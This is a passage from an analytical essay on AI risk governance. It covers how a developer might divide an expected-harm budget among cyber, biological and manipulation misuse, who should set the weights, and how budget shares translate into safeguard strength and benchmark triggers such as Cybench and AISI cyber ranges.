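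With the cap, cyber and biology together use $55 million, and the optimisation assigns the other $55 million to manipulation. The developer would accept more manipulation risk than cyber risk from a coding model, which makes little sense. This happens because the formula keeps adding risk for any benefit until the budget is used up. But the budget is only an upper limit, so the developer can leave part of it unused, and could also cap manipulation.

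Raising the biology cap from $5 million to $6 million would allow $10 million more cyber risk. In this example, that would add about as much benefit as raising the whole budget from $110 million to $130 million. Product teams that want a stronger coding model would therefore gain more from arguing for a looser biology cap than from arguing about cyber misuse. A safer way to allow more cyber risk is to reduce the spillover, for example by filtering dangerous biological text out of the training data. Halving the spillover rate would double the cyber risk that fits under the same cap.

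*CENTRY* divides risk among a system's data, hardware and models, and counts the effects of interactions between them as part of their shares. This keeps the sum simple, but a developer that handled spillover the same way would have trouble seeing that its model's coding ability was using up the biology share.

### A reserve

The estimates will contain errors and the list of scenarios will be incomplete, so the developer should leave part of the budget unassigned. If it holds back 20%, or $22 million, it has $88 million to divide. Without spillover or caps, the square-root curve assigns $72 million to cyber misuse and $8 million to each of the other two scenarios.

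With spillover and the $5 million cap on biology, the reserve barely affects the coding model. Cyber risk stays at about $50 million because the biology cap already limited it, and only manipulation's share shrinks, from $55 million to $33 million.

A 20% reserve is enough if no scenario's true risk is more than 25% above its estimate. That margin is small, given that human and simulated experts differed tenfold over ransomware. To cover a tenfold underestimate, the developer would have to hold back 90% of the budget, leaving only $11 million to divide. Other fields accept margins at least this large. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* mentions safety factors of 100 to 1,000 in pharmacology.

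It would be clearer to account for known uncertainty by using high estimates, and to keep the reserve for scenarios that nobody has listed. The cryptographic attacks of 2026 would have been one such scenario. The developer should then draw on the reserve only when it discovers an unlisted scenario, because a reserve that product teams can claim whenever they need more room is no different from the other shares.

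### Limiting the chance of a catastrophe

Expected harm treats a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage the same as a certain loss of $500 million, because 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million. But a steady yearly loss is much easier for insurers and governments to plan for. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) keeps the two cases separate by defining risk as a set of "triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

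A budget of expected harm does limit the risk of catastrophes to some extent. With $110 million, the chance of a $50 billion disaster cannot exceed 0.22% a year, since a higher chance would exceed the whole budget by itself. The limit is very loose for smaller disasters. The same budget would permit an 11% chance of a $1 billion disaster every year, and Anterola and colleagues cite laws in California and New York that count damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic.

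The developer can therefore add a second limit, such as a chance of no more than 0.1% a year that the model contributes to any disaster of $50 billion or more. To divide this limit, it can use Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances:

chance of A or B or C ≤ chance of A + chance of B + chance of C

The developer might allow a 0.05% chance of catastrophe from cyber misuse, 0.01% from biological misuse and 0.04% from manipulation. If it meets all three limits, it also meets the total limit, whether or not the catastrophes are related. Each scenario now has two limits, one on expected harm and one on the chance of catastrophe, and the developer can use one to help set the other. For example, a 0.01% chance of $50 billion in harm is $5 million of expected harm, which is one way to arrive at the $5 million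 cap on biological misuse.

Adding up the chances of the events can be more cautious than necessary, and Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) calculate by how much in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. The sum is exactly the chance that at least one event happens if no two can happen together. If the events are independent and the limit is 1%, the true chance is about 0.99%, so hardly any of the permitted risk goes unused. But if N equally likely events always happen together, the true chance is only 1/N of the sum. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), a paper on running electricity grids, adds that dividing the limit differently can't remove this excess caution, because it comes from ignoring the overlap between events.

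For AI the overlap could be large, since one way around a model's safeguards might help several kinds of attacker at once. The sum would then overstate the chance of a disaster, which is an error on the safe side. But it would also miss losses that add up across scenarios. If one such failure led to losses of $20 billion in each of the three scenarios, the total would be $60 billion, yet no single scenario would count as a $50 billion disaster. The developer therefore needs a separate scenario for failures that affect many kinds of misuse together.

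### Algorithms that improve on equal division

Control engineers often have to divide a limit on the chance of failure, for example among the obstacles a vehicle might hit. Equal division is simple, but *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes it as generally conservative, meaning it makes the vehicle more cautious than the overall limit requires.

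Ono and colleagues explain the reason with the example of a racing car. The driver wants to finish as fast as possible with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. If she keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere, she wastes some of this allowance on the straights, where driving close to the wall saves no time. She should stay well away from the wall on the straights so that she can drive closer to it at the corners.

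Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, turn this idea into an algorithm:

1. Divide the permitted risk equally and find the best plan under that division.
2. Compare each share with the risk that the plan actually takes.
3. Where a share is larger than the plan needs, take away part of the excess.
4. Give what is left over, in equal parts, to the limits that are holding the plan back.
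5. Find the best plan again, and repeat until the improvement is negligible.

Ono and Williams tested their algorithm on 237 randomly generated problems with a permitted failure probability of 5%. Its plans failed 3.8% of the time. An older method was so cautious that its plans failed less than 0.001% of the time, and they required almost four times as much control effort. The new algorithm took a third of a second on average, compared with 212 seconds for a method based on random sampling that found slightly worse plans. Ono and Williams could not prove that their algorithm always finds the best division of risk, although it came close in their tests.

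An AI developer could use the same steps without knowing any benefit curves. Suppose it starts with an equal division of about $37 million each, and finds that the planned coding model would cause only $10 million of harm through biological misuse and $10 million through manipulation. That leaves about $53 million unused. If only the cyber misuse limit is restricting the model, the developer can raise that share to $90 million. This matches the result with the square-root curve, but only because the example assumes $10 million of harm in each of the other two scenarios.

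When two limits constrain the model at once, the method divides the spare risk equally between them, even if one matters far more to the model's usefulness. It stops once every limit is binding. The method is also designed to use all of the permitted risk. This is sensible for a racing car, because the driver chose the limit knowing that she would use it. But a developer that doesn't need its biology share could leave it unused and avoid adding that risk.

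Even engineers have no complete solution to the problem of dividing risk. According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey of optimisation under limits on probability, it is unclear how to find the best division in general. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) write that shares fixed in advance often lead to overly cautious plans, because the best division can change as conditions do. They also warn that methods that alternate between optimising the division and the controller, holding the other fixed, may never settle on even a locally best answer. A developer that sets its shares, designs safeguards to fit them and then revises the shares could have the same problem.

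### Harms with no common unit

The worked example measures all three scenarios in dollars. This is reasonable for cyber misuse, but for the other two it assumes a dollar value for deaths and injuries, which is difficult to set. The Californian and New York definition of a catastrophe covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Dividing the second threshold by the first gives $20 million per person, but the legislators were setting a trigger for regulation and probably did not intend to put a dollar value on a life.

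The dollar value assigned to each death greatly affects how much risk the biology share permits. At $20 million per death, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts as $2 trillion of harm, so a $10 million share permits a one in 200,000 chance of such an epidemic each year. At $2 million per death, the same share permits a one in 20,000 chance. In the forecasting study on biological risk, the median specialist thought that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. If one model accounted for all of that increase, its safeguards would have to prevent 99.96% of it to stay within the share at $20 million per death, or 99.6% at $2 million.

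Alternatively, the developer can keep separate budgets, for example one in dollars for cyber misuse and one in deaths for biological misuse. The optimisation still works, but it produces one price of risk for dollars and another for deaths. The developer doesn't have to state an exchange rate between the two.

Separate limits still imply a ratio between the seriousness of different harms. In the example with the cap, $1 million more for biology was worth about as much to the developer as $20 million more for the budget as a whole. By refusing to raise the cap, the developer in effect treats biological harm as at least twenty times as serious as other harm of the same nominal size. It may well want to, but it should work out the ratio and check that it can defend that number.

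Mass manipulation is harder to measure in any unit. Fraud losses can be counted in dollars, but there is no accepted figure for the harm of misleading voters or eroding trust in the news. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover harmful manipulation, though perhaps not diffuse effects like these. A developer could put the measurable harm in the dollar budget and set fixed rules for the rest, since leaving it out entirely would amount to valuing it at zero.

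### Errors shared between scenarios

Independent errors in the scenario estimates partly cancel out, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. Suppose a developer estimates the risk in each of nine cyber scenarios at $10 million, with a typical error of $5 million. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the $90 million total is $15 million. If all nine estimates are wrong in the same direction for the same reason, it is $45 million.

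SaferAI's nine estimates probably share many of their errors, since they rely on the same simulated experts and the same two benchmarks. A shared source of error is easier to see in the calculations by Anterola and colleagues. They estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this total among the types of attack. If the true total is $1 trillion, the estimated harm from AI doubles for every type of attack.

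Optimisation makes even independent errors in the risk estimates more harmful. Suppose two capabilities are equally useful and equally dangerous, but the experts underestimate the risk of one by half. That capability seems to offer twice as much benefit per unit of risk, so the developer expands it. Because the calculation systematically favours capabilities whose risk the experts have underestimated, the true total risk will tend to exceed the budget even if the experts' errors average out to zero.

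Murray and colleagues propose representing shared causes with Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain events and record how the probability of one depends on others. A developer could include one node for "someone finds a general way around the safeguards" and connect it to phishing, malware and fraud. If new evidence made that event more likely, the estimates for all three would rise. However, a network of many scenarios would be expensive because of the extra expert judgements it requires.

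A simpler check is to change one shared assumption at a time and repeat the calculation. If the developer assumes that global cybercrime costs $500 billion and the true figure is $1 trillion, a model expected to cause $90 million of cyber harm would cause $180 million, which is more than the entire budget. To keep the harm within $90 million even then, the developer would have to plan for $45 million.

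## Who judges the benefits and decides the division

The calculation for the coding model began with weights of 3, 1 and 1 for the benefits that come with the three kinds of risk, and somebody has to choose those weights. Campos and colleagues want "expert input" to guide the division, but they do not specify which experts, or whether expertise can settle the choice.

How much damage ransomware groups will do with a new model is a factual question, and cybercrime specialists are more likely than other people to get close to the answer, even if nobody knows it. How much extra ransomware is acceptable in exchange for faster programming is a value judgement, on which a cybercrime specialist has no more authority than a nurse whose hospital might be attacked.

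Assessing a benefit involves both questions of fact, such as how many hours a coding model saves or how many software flaws it helps to repair, and a value judgment about what people should put up with in return.

Disagreements about facts and values also need different treatment. If one specialist expects 200 attacks and another expects 400, the average of 300 is a sensible estimate because their errors may partly cancel out. If one person would accept $2 million of ransomware damage to prevent a death and another would accept $20 million, the average of $11 million may be a fair compromise, but it is no more accurate than either figure, and whoever uses it should describe it as a compromise.

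Value judgements can also affect the risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone setting a limit under uncertainty has to weigh the risk of allowing something too dangerous against the risk of blocking something safe. An expert who adds a safety margin to an estimate without saying so has made that choice for everybody else. It is better for experts to give honest ranges and for whoever sets the budget to decide openly how cautious to be.

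### Swing weighting

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for turning value judgements into numbers. It scores each option on several criteria and gives each criterion a weight. Ziosi and colleagues list it among the standard techniques of risk management but consider such techniques largely untested for frontier AI.

Swing weighting is a common way to obtain the weights. It avoids asking how important biology is compared with programming, because the answer depends on how much biology and how much programming are at stake. Instead, it asks people to compare specific improvements, or "swings". Suppose the developer of the coding model expects three benefits, with invented ranges:

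| Benefit per year | Least the model might provide | Most it might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Programming time saved | 0 | 100 million hours |
| Biology projects finished early | 0 | 1,000 |
| Office writing time saved | 0 | 100 million hours |

Each member of a panel then goes through five steps:

1. Imagine a model at the bottom of all three ranges.
2. Choose the one benefit you would most like to raise to the top of its range, and give that swing 100 points. One member chooses programming.
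3. Compare the other swings with the first. The member considers the biology swing 60% as valuable and the writing swing 40% as valuable, so they get 60 and 40 points.
4. Divide by the total of 200 points. The weights are 50%, 30% and 20%.
5. Check what the points imply. Here, 1,000 biology projects are worth 60 million hours of programming, or about thirty years of full-time work per project. An hour of programming is worth two and a half hours of office writing. If either result seems absurd, change the points.

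With the logarithmic benefit curve and a budget of $110 million, these weights give cyber misuse $55 million, biological misuse $33 million and manipulation $22 million. This assumes that going from the bottom to the top of each range multiplies the risk in the matching scenario by the same factor.

Suppose that a second member, a doctor, gives biology 100 points, programming 80 and writing 20. The permitted risk from biological misuse is then $55 million. The doctor has raised it by valuing medical research highly, though a doctor worried about epidemics might want it lowered. Giving biology few points would not express that worry either, since it would mean that the research is worth little.

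The panel therefore has to weigh harms separately from benefits, and it can use the same method. A member might give 100 points to preventing 100 deaths and 50 points to preventing $1 billion of ransomware damage. Those scores treat one death as equivalent to $20 million of damage.

Experiments have found several biases in weights of this kind. The most serious for a risk budget is probably that people pay too little attention to the ranges. If the model can save at most 50 million hours of programming instead of 100 million, the swing is worth about half as much and should get half as many points relative to the others. People usually cut the points by less than that, and a member who leaves them unchanged has unknowingly doubled the value of each hour. As a result, a developer could list a trivial benefit and it could still get substantial weight.

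People also tend to give a benefit more total weight when the list breaks it into parts. If "programming time saved" becomes "faster new software", "faster repairs" and "an easier start for beginners", the three entries will probably get more points in total than the single entry did. A product team could therefore enlarge the cyber share just by splitting the programming benefits into more entries.

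Other biases are harder to exploit but still distort the result. People spread points too evenly, which favours minor benefits. They overrate measures, such as benchmark scores, that only stand in for what they care about. A person may also give different weights when an analyst asks differently, for example by offering direct trades between two benefits.

An analyst can reduce these problems by varying the ranges, splitting and merging the entries, and asking the same question in two ways. The developer should then recalculate the shares with each resulting set of weights. Ziosi and colleagues mention Robust Decision Making, a technique from climate planning that tests options against many plausible futures. A panel could similarly look for a division that most members find acceptable under their own weights, even if no member ranks it first.

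### Who would sit on the panel

No single group could answer all the questions. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers and about weak points in society. A panel for the coding model might look like this:

| Members | What they can judge | Interests to declare |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in cybercrime, biosecurity and fraud | Probability and size of harms | Contracts with AI developers |
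| The developer's engineers and product staff | The model's likely abilities and uses | Salary and shares |
| Economists and business customers | Size of benefits, and what users would do without the model | Access to better or cheaper tools |
| Government security officials | Number and intentions of attackers | Their agency's own use of the model |
| People exposed to the harms, and randomly chosen citizens | What the benefits are worth and which harms are unacceptable | Jobs or investments that depend on AI |

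The middle column omits the developer's strategic priorities because only the developer can judge them, but the panel can ask whether anyone outside the company benefits from them.

Committees usually handle conflicts of interest by requiring members to disclose them and excluding those with large ones. The US Food and Drug Administration screens members of its advisory committees for financial interests, and can grant a waiver when it needs a particular person's knowledge. Strict exclusion would rule out many of the people who understand the most capable AI models, because they work for, advise or have family ties to the companies that make them. Koessler and colleagues, for example, disclose that one author's spouse owns part of a frontier AI company. A workable rule might let people with a stake supply facts but not vote on the weights.

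Campos and colleagues propose a similar separation inside the company. Senior managers make decisions about risk, and a chief risk officer advises and challenges them but does not decide. Internal auditors report to a committee of the board, and outside auditors check the work again. Without such advisers, Campos and colleagues expect the company to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety. Applying this separation to the budget would stop the head of the coding product from choosing the weights that determine how much cyber risk the product may carry.

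A chief risk officer is still an employee, though, and a panel that the developer selects, pays and can dismiss is not independent either. An outside body could appoint the panel's members, and the panel could publish each member's points and reasons so that others can see whether the company's employees gave programming twice as many points as everyone else did.

Koessler and colleagues describe another protection, giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person would judge how much AI helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the pathogen, and others the remaining steps up to its release. None of them can easily tell which answer would keep the total below the limit. This works for factual estimates but not for weights, because members need to see what their weights imply to check them.

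The panel's authority matters as much as its membership. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that regulators, users and developers all need a part in deciding how much residual risk to tolerate. It also explains that in safety engineering a "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. The two roles are compatible if others set the limit and the risk owner decides only within it.

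A purely advisory panel would leave both decisions to the developer, and many specialists doubt that this would work. In the expert survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several participants stressed third-party evaluation and legal limits. Several also doubted that companies would halt development at a threshold while their competitors continued. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 51% to 78% of the experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. Almost 97% thought an immediate halt was technically feasible, so the doubts are about companies' willingness to stop.

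### Strategy as a reason to accept risk

The dispute over the proposal is mostly about the developer's strategy. Accepting more cyber risk because coding ability helps the public is different from accepting it because the company has decided to compete in coding.

One argument for dividing risk according to a developer's strategy is efficiency. If society will tolerate a certain amount of harm from AI, it should get as much benefit as possible in return, and a developer that is good at coding will probably produce more benefit per unit of risk in coding than in biology. Established safety practice allows some trading between risks. Ziosi and colleagues cite the principle of "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much.

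For example, the US space industry used to have a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that it switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the previous total of 90. A launch can now carry more risk from debris if it carries less from gas and blast. This trade is easier to defend than one between ransomware and epidemics, because all three hazards injure or kill people.

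Supporters can also point out that developers already divide risk. A company that builds strong filters against biological misuse and weak ones against fraud has accepted more fraud, whether or not anyone discussed it. Campos and colleagues observe that such choices amount to a risk tolerance that outsiders mostly cannot see. Once a developer publishes how it divides risk, a bank can object to the share given to fraud, and a journalist can compare that share with last year's. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along.

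These arguments support a published division based on benefits, but they give much less support to counting strategy separately. If the developer prioritizes coding because it can do a lot of good with it, the estimate of benefits already includes that good, and counting it again under strategy would inflate the cyber share. If the priority is a response to a rival winning customers, the advantage belongs to the company. The developer can reasonably use its strategy to show which benefits it is able to deliver, and could use it to choose between two divisions that are equally good for the public.

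A developer earns money from a strong coding model, but the harm can fall on outsiders, such as a hospital that never bought the model and has to pay for a ransomware attack it helped carry out. In MIT's survey, experts rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for addressing them. MIT concludes that this mismatch gives the responsible parties poor incentives.

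The best reply is that every hazardous industry has this mismatch. People who live near a nuclear plant didn't design it, for example. Many outsiders also benefit from AI, including the hospital if its software has fewer flaws. But as MIT notes, other industries correct this mismatch with binding standards, enforcement and liability, which are new or missing for AI. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the compensation and protection that outsiders actually receive.

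A limit on total risk also does not protect any particular group. Many regulators therefore limit the risk to each individual as well, often to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A risk budget could include similar protection, for example by capping the expected harm to hospitals regardless of the overall share given to cyber threats.

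**Revenue can overstate or understate a model's social benefit.** Suppose a coding model earns $2 billion, of which $1.8 billion would otherwise have gone to an equally good rival. The public gains little from that $1.8 billion. A tool that repairs flaws in free software, by contrast, may earn nothing yet protect millions of people.

Maritime regulators have nevertheless used revenue in this way. To decide how much risk shipping may create, they estimated aviation's benefit per death it causes, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues warn that this would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. One argument for revenue is that it at least shows what customers will pay for, whereas a developer can easily claim to benefit humanity. That is a reason to use revenue as one piece of evidence, corrected for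 sales taken from rivals and for benefits nobody pays for.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead takes society's view, asking what chance of catastrophe a "benevolent social planner" would accept in return for faster growth. It observes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of roughly 10% to 25% while continuing to build, possibly because they believe others would build the same systems anyway. Whatever their reasons, the risk a company is willing to run is poor evidence of the risk society would choose.

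Giving developers a risk budget encourages them to use it. Campos and colleagues themselves write that developers "spend" risk. A team with an unused share has a reason to remove an annoying filter.

The reply is to add a duty to keep reducing risk below the limit. British safety regulation calls this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the UK nuclear industry, a plant's risk is unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if its chance of killing a member of the public is more than 1 in 10,000 per year. A chance below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement.

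Suppose that the coding model's cyber share is $55 million and its residual risk is $40 million, which falls in that middle range. The developer could take three further measures:

| Measure | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Required under ALARP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of accounts | $3 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Identity checks for advanced features | $12 million | $10 million | Probably, as the cost is only slightly higher |
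| Human review of every conversation | $500 million | $1 million | No |

An ordinary budget would require none of these, because the model is already $15 million below its limit. Under ALARP the share is only a ceiling, and the developer can move the unused $15 million to another scenario only after showing that it has also reduced the risk in that scenario as far as practicable.

Under ALARP, if cost includes lost revenue, a developer could still argue that the cost of any restriction on its best-selling capability is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Its commercial strategy would then influence the division of risk again. A regulator would have to decide which costs count and how large a disproportion is "gross".

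Catastrophes are harder still. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem by letting the risk owner stop reducing the risk once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate. But no cost is disproportionate if the harm is infinite, so ALARP can only help if somebody first gives the harm a finite value or limits its probability directly.

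**Some harms should not be traded for benefits.** The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue him however many viewers there are, because no viewer's loss is comparable to his. Someone who agrees may also think that no amount of convenience for programmers could justify deaths in an epidemic.

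Ziosi and colleagues ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. They also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical decisions.

The strongest reply is that Scanlon's technician is certain to suffer, while a risk budget covers small probabilities of harm. People accept a slight chance of death whenever they drive to a shop, and any limit above zero trades some risk of death for something else. Refusing all such trades would rule out medicines and bridges as well as AI models.

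The objection does support stricter treatment of very large harms, and some regulators already apply it. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. An AI developer could apply such a rule to epidemics, or set a fixed cap on the risk from biological weapons that no benefit can raise.

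### When every developer spends a full budget

Campos and colleagues hold that the risk tolerance belongs to society. If so, a single developer is entitled to at most part of it. Suppose society accepts $500 million of expected harm and there are five developers. If each causes the full amount, the total is $2.5 billion. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the total through democratically legitimate processes, and Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

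A regulator could divide the total equally, giving each of the five companies $100 million. It could also divide it in proportion to their number of users, or sell permits, as some governments do for carbon emissions. Equal shares are simple and favour small companies. Permits would go to whoever can earn the most from risk, which brings back the problem with commercial value. Every method has to leave room for new companies, or the existing ones will hold all the permitted risk.

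Besides dividing the total risk among developers, the regulator needs to limit each hazard across all of them, as US law does for pesticides. Without such limits, all five developers might give 55% of their risk budgets to cyber misuse, because coding is profitable. Together they would create $275 million of cyber risk, even if society would have accepted only $150 million.

Even the harm each developer causes is hard to determine. Suppose five equally capable models are available, and criminals with access to any one of them would do $100 million of extra damage a year. Removing one model would prevent none of this damage, because the criminals would switch to another. Each model therefore adds no risk if the other four are available, even though the five together are responsible for the full $100 million.

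One solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the harm each model adds over every possible order in which the models could arrive. The first to arrive adds $100 million and the others add nothing. Each of the five models is first in one fifth of the orders, so each is charged $20 million. The charges always add up to the total harm. But the calculation becomes difficult when models differ in ability and safeguards. Criminals will also tend to choose the least protected model, so a careful developer could reasonably object to being charged for harm done with a careless developer's model.

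Developers can also avoid counting the total risk by measuring only how much a new model adds to the risk from models already on the market. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to $25 million of risk. Ten models in a row that add $20 million each would all pass, but together they would raise the total risk by $200 million. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to slowly boiling a frog. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls it "risk creep".

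The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the companies are aware of the problem. In its report, the Forum considers a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 level of risk, and objects that this could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The objection is fair if one company adopts the baseline alone, but much weaker if a regulator imposes it on everybody. Developers in other countries might still escape it.

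### Asking the public

Stelling and colleagues checked developers' safety policies for the public consultation that Campos and colleagues recommend. They gave at least two companies a score of 0% because they found no sign that either had asked the public or regulators what level of risk is acceptable.

Few people openly oppose involving the public in these decisions. The Frontier Model Forum writes that deciding on acceptable trade-offs requires inclusive public debate and input from diverse groups. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that bring several such groups together, but they list turning participants' views into concrete decisions about risk as an open problem.

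*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, suggests that the public first deliberate on acceptable failure rates and that international standards bodies then turn the agreed rates into technical requirements. It holds that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can decide these rates. It cites aviation's one-in-a-billion limit as a precedent, but a regulator derived that number from an accident rate and some rough assumptions, so it is a better example of a clear limit than of public deliberation.

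According to the proposal, setting an acceptable failure rate is also harder for AI than it was for aviation. AI is moving into work such as emergency response and medical triage, where people used to rely on instinct. Nobody has agreed on a rate for these decisions, and there is no accident record from which to derive one.

Surveys give some idea of how much AI risk people would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 Australians:

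- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- Half would reject even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would even support a 50-year delay.
- 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

These answers suggest a much lower tolerance for risk than the 10% to 25% that some company heads have mentioned, but they are less useful for setting an exact number. Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting a delay, and they might answer differently if it meant forgoing a medical treatment. An aviation standard is also hard to apply, because the risk of a flight falls mainly on people who chose to board, and an AI model has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The low trust in companies bears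 more directly on who should divide the risk, because it suggests that many people would not accept a developer's division as legitimate even if the calculation were sound.

None of these questions is about dividing a risk. Somebody who rejects a 1% chance of catastrophe might still accept more ransomware in exchange for better software, or might accept less improvement in software to have less ransomware. A group of randomly chosen citizens could spend a few days hearing from specialists and then compare specific divisions. One division might allow $55 million of cyber risk and $33 million of biological risk, and another might allow $80 million of cyber risk and $5 million of biological risk. The developer would have to show what the model could do under each division.

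## Turning each share into capability limits and safeguards

The developer has to convert a share of risk, such as $90 million for cyber misuse, into a limit on the model's capability and a minimum strength for its safeguards, so that engineers know what to build.

### The three-way relation

In the three-way relation that Campos and colleagues describe, the tolerated risk and the model's capability together determine how strong the safeguards must be. For a single scenario, the share is the tolerated risk:

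minimum reduction = 1 − (share ÷ expected harm before safeguards)

Suppose the coding model would cause $300 million of expected cyber harm a year without safeguards. The earlier calculation with the square-root curve gave it a cyber share of $90 million. That is 30% of the harm, so safeguards or restricted access have to remove the other 70%.

Two measures together could achieve this. If restricting access removes 40% of the harm and filters stop half of the rest, 30% of the harm remains (0.6 × 0.5). But people who get past the access checks are probably more skilled than average, so filters may stop less than half of the remaining harm.

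The same equation can set a limit on capability. If a developer's safeguards remove only 50% of the harm, the limit is a model that would cause $180 million in harm without them.

| Expected harm before safeguards | Reduction needed for a $90 million share |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% |
| $180 million | 50% |
| $300 million | 70% |
| $900 million | 90% |
| $9 billion | 99% |

Small safeguard failures matter more as the model becomes more dangerous. If the risk without safeguards is $900 million, safeguards that remove 80% of it instead of 90% leave $180 million, twice the $90 million share.

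### The Cybench illustration

In the framework's invented Cybench example, a score of 60% is the KRI threshold, security level 3 is the matching KCI level, and the tolerance is a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage. If the score rises and the tolerance stays the same, the security level has to rise too.

The security levels rate how hard a model is to steal. A criminal who can open an account to use a public model has no need to steal it, so protection against theft could not keep the risk below 1% alone. The developer would also need a KCI for misuse by customers, which Campos and colleagues treat as a separate category.

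The most capable models have since passed 60% by a wide margin. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges, and it solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models. It can still distinguish between weaker models. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's coding model solved only 25% of the challenges with ten attempts at each.

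A score also depends on how the tester runs the benchmark. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a specialised cybersecurity model, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 challenges (82%) in at least one of three long attempts. When the testers split the challenges into 171 guided steps and allowed one short attempt at each, the strongest comparison model scored 56.1%. The two methods measure different things, but a developer bound only by "60% on Cybench" could choose whichever kept its model below the trigger. The rule must therefore specify the number of attempts and the computing budget.

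Once a frontier developer's models saturate a benchmark, the trigger stays on permanently. Two models can both score 100% even if one would cause $300 million of harm and the other $900 million. The first needs safeguards that remove 70% of the harm and the second needs 90%, but the developer cannot tell from the score which requirement applies.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates models' abilities from the difficulty of the individual tasks they solve on benchmarks including Cybench. This gets more information out of old benchmarks, but when a model solves every task, the results give only a lower bound on its ability.

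### Harder tests and how long they last

Cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack, are the obvious replacement. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A trigger at 60% on this range would have given no early warning, because no tested model scored between zero and 100%.

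The result does not necessarily mean the models would succeed against real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security team to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, which would help with the lack of a security team.

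Other benchmarks have gone out of date quickly. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues listed CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real software flaws, as a promising KRI because the best success rate they cited was about 20%. Anthropic had already reported 83% for Mythos Preview in April, and it dropped the benchmark as saturated by September. A developer should therefore prepare several triggers of increasing difficulty before training. It also needs a default for a model that exceeds them all, such as assuming the highest plausible harm until a better test exists.

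### Expected harm under different release conditions

To account for who can use a model, Anterola and colleagues multiply their expected-harm formula by a release factor:

expected harm = release factor × attack volume × chance of success × harm per success

The release factor is 1 for a public API, which lets anyone send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The factor is 2 for open weights, which people can download, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

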